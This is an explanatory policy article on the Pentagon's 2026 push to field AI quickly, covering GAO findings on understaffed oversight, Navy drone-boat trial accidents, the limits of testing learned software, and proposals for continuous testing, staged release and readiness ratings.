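In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told the armed forces to become "AI-first". It set new deadlines, including one for the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) within 30 days of their release. The June memorandum repeated this target. The January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracts and hiring unless the law sets them.

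The stated reason is military competition. Rivals are investing heavily in AI, and a model that spends a year in approval may be several versions out of date when troops receive it. In a November 2025 speech on weapons purchasing, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the Pentagon would accept more disappointing purchases so that troops would lack needed equipment less often. The administration does not present this as sacrificing safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists robust and controllable systems among the memorandum's aims.

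In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept that the Pentagon needed to remove many of the old barriers but object that it has not built the capacity to judge what it adopts. They write that the June memorandum called for reliable AI but did not name an office to check for it or direct funding to the work. The test office had lost much of its staff, and the other candidate for the job, the Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, was also short-staffed.

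GAO later confirmed the second shortage. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026. By April the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. A council meant to settle problems between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

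GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) puts the number of reported AI uses across the Pentagon at 378. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use each. Four said that no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases cannot give a reliable rate for all 378, but they show that more than one office had a gap between policy and practice.

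Commercial developers test their models before release, but the public finds more faults in the first month. The Pentagon can use those results, but they seldom cover military tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite a rare comparison from 2024, in which Maven correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. The software has changed since then, and the comparison measured how well objects in images were identified, not whether commanders chose the right targets. A newer comparison would be valuable because US forces have since used Maven in a war.

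Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but GAO's findings support the argument about staffing. The claim that the Pentagon does not have enough evaluators anywhere is harder to check because some testing is secret. Congress had also authorised a team to evaluate AI and a protected environment for testing it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon had set up neither by August, although both deadlines had passed.

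### The Navy's drone boats

Realistic testing can reveal problems, as trials of uncrewed boats off California showed in 2025. Reuters reported in August that one boat had stalled during a trial the month before. While officials were trying to correct the software, a second boat hit the first boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

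In another trial some weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved a combination of software failures and human error. The problems included poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

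The Wall Street Journal described a third trial, in May, in which more than a dozen BlackSea boats running software from the defence company Anduril stopped responding to commands and sat idle. Stopping was a safety feature, and it may be the right response when something goes wrong on a single boat in open water. In a group, a stopped boat is an obstacle that the others have to detect and avoid. Testing one boat at a time, or testing the hull and the software separately, would not have exposed this problem.

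Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of weapons development and that it tests to find them. This is a good answer, because a failed trial doesn't necessarily prove that a product is bad, and it is much better to discover that a boat stalls during a test off California than in battle. Developers who never see a failure are probably making their tests too easy, as the Navy did with Aegis before the Vincennes accident.

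But the reply is convincing only if the developers correct the faults and repeat the trial before the Navy relies on the boats. It also does not excuse dangerous trials. The captain of the support boat, like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, was exposed to software that its developers knew was unfinished. Navy personnel warned after the May trial that the problems could kill people. Directive 3000.09 offers people in this position little protection, because it excludes unarmed boats and its senior reviews do not cover each trial.

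### Why older test methods struggle

Testers of conventional weapons can often try a few conditions and estimate performance in between. If a radar detects an aircraft at 50 and 70 kilometres, it will probably detect the same aircraft at 60. Testers can rely less on such estimates for software trained on data, because a change of sensor or background can abruptly alter its output.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as weather, light and the type of target, and each has four settings. That makes 4^10, or about a million, combinations, and at 100 trials a day, testing them all would take 29 years. A few dozen well-chosen trials can cover every pair of settings at least once, but they may still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Several faults and events coincided on the night USS Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft.

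Updates make old test results less useful. Suppose a unit can run 50 realistic trials a month and the developer replaces the model every three months, so each version gets 150 trials. If none fails, the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate is probably below 2%. After two years the unit has run 1,200 trials. If all of them had tested the same system without a failure, the limit would fall to 0.25%, but they are split among eight versions, and results for one may not hold for the next.

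Combat data is scarce because wars are rare and enemies hide their equipment. Enemies also change their behaviour once they learn how a system recognises them, so even good data from the last war may mislead testers about the next one. Some of the shortage is avoidable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts did not secure the rights to it.

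The purchasing system adds to these problems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) found that the Pentagon's policies did not yet match the practice of leading companies, which test repeatedly while they are still changing the design. The military usually leaves operational testing until near the end of development. That suits an aircraft whose design is fixed, but software that keeps changing may have no finished version to test.

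### Repeated tests, staged release and readiness ratings

One answer is to test continuously. Before anyone uses a new version, testers run it on a set of cases whose correct answers they know. They can also let the new version process live data without showing its output to operators, as researchers did with the sepsis model in Massachusetts. These tests are quick enough for a 30-day schedule. But developers may gradually tune the software to the test cases, so testers need to keep some cases secret and add new ones.

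Kane and Chaudhry propose that universities and federally funded research centres should do much of this testing. They want testers to compare each version with human analysts on classified data, try to provoke false statements, and measure how carefully operators check the output when working at wartime speed. With independent testing, the Pentagon would depend less on results from the companies selling the products, but it and the companies would still have to give the testers access to secret data and models.

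Tests with operators take longer than tests on stored cases, but they reveal problems that stored cases cannot. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testing, already recommends studying calibrated trust and how people and machines work together while developers can still change the design. Testers would then examine earlier some of the questions that the Army and Navy usually left to operational testing. The guidebook is only advisory, though, and the Pentagon may not have the testers needed to follow it.

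Staged release limits the harm from faults that tests miss. A new version goes first to a few trained users on low-risk tasks, where someone checks every answer, and goes to more users only if the results are good. By the 3/n rule, 300 checked uses without a serious error would suggest an error rate below about 1%. Staged release could allow careful testing within the 30-day target, because a model can reach its first users within a month without reaching three million people or a targeting team. It works less well for rare dangers, such as an attack, that may not arise in the early stages.

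Readiness ratings are meant to show commanders how far a system's development has progressed. The Pentagon's usual technology readiness scale has nine levels, from basic research to equipment proven in missions. In a paper on technological readiness, Browne and Bailey propose a similar scale for AI that would account for reliability and trustworthiness. On the usual scale, a model that reached the top level in one war could keep that rating in another climate, against another enemy and after several updates.

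A useful rating would apply to a particular version, task and set of conditions, and would fall when any of them changed. It could also cover how well operators understand the system. Testers could show operators a mixture of right and wrong outputs and count how many of each they accept. An operator who accepts 95% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones is hardly using judgement, whatever their training. The overall rating should be no higher than the lowest rating for any part, because an accurate model does not make up for operators who cannot tell when the model is wrong.

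### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also kills people. The Patriot failure at Dhahran strongly supports this, since specialists had already written the correction to the timing error when the Scud killed 28 soldiers. Delay can also leave troops with an older model that makes more mistakes than the new one. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, adds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that a major war might not leave enough time to redesign training, supply chains and tactics around autonomous drones.

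Supporters most often cite Ukraine, whose forces put new drones into combat early, tell the makers what went wrong and may receive an improved version within weeks. This is strong evidence that users in the field can find faults developers missed, but it is weaker evidence for the United States in peacetime, because American units do not get daily feedback from combat. Many Ukrainian drones are also cheap enough to lose, and a unit under attack may have no better alternative.

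The Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers in Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. Fielding the drones early revealed the problem, as supporters of faster fielding would expect. But Anduril also lost its users' trust, a risk that critics of fielding untested systems warn about.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing AI into service can slow its adoption, because operators will avoid systems whose failures nobody has studied. Steckler also expects trust to determine how widely the military uses AI, and recommends modernising tests instead of abolishing them. The experiment with West Point cadets gives some support to this view, since they followed an adviser more readily when told that it was well tested. But troops can also trust a poor system too much, as the Patriot crews did, which leads to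 accidents rather than disuse.

Neither side has counted how many people earlier fielding would save or kill. An invented example shows which numbers would matter. Suppose that a new system would save two lives a month and that testing delays it by six months, so 12 people die whom it would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 200 people before anyone found it in use, and that testing would catch it 80% of the time. Testing then saves 16 lives on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 200), so the delay is worthwhile. If the fault would kill only 20 people, testing saves 1.6 lives on average and early fielding is better.

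This favours early use of a cheap drone that falls harmlessly into a field when it fails, and longer testing of an air defence system or software that helps rank a thousand targets a day. A single rule such as 30 days for every new model doesn't account for that difference, unless it applies only to the first stage of release.

Much of the delay also comes from security approval rather than from checking whether AI works. Officials must certify that software will not make a military network less secure before it can run there, which Kane and Chaudhry estimate takes 12 to 18 months. They propose letting frequently updated models start with provisional approval and continuous security monitoring, while keeping a separate accuracy test that nobody could waive. This could save the Pentagon more time than shortening trials that last a few weeks. Cutting the test office's staff does not speed up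 security approvals, and it may lengthen trials if developers have to wait for a qualified reviewer.
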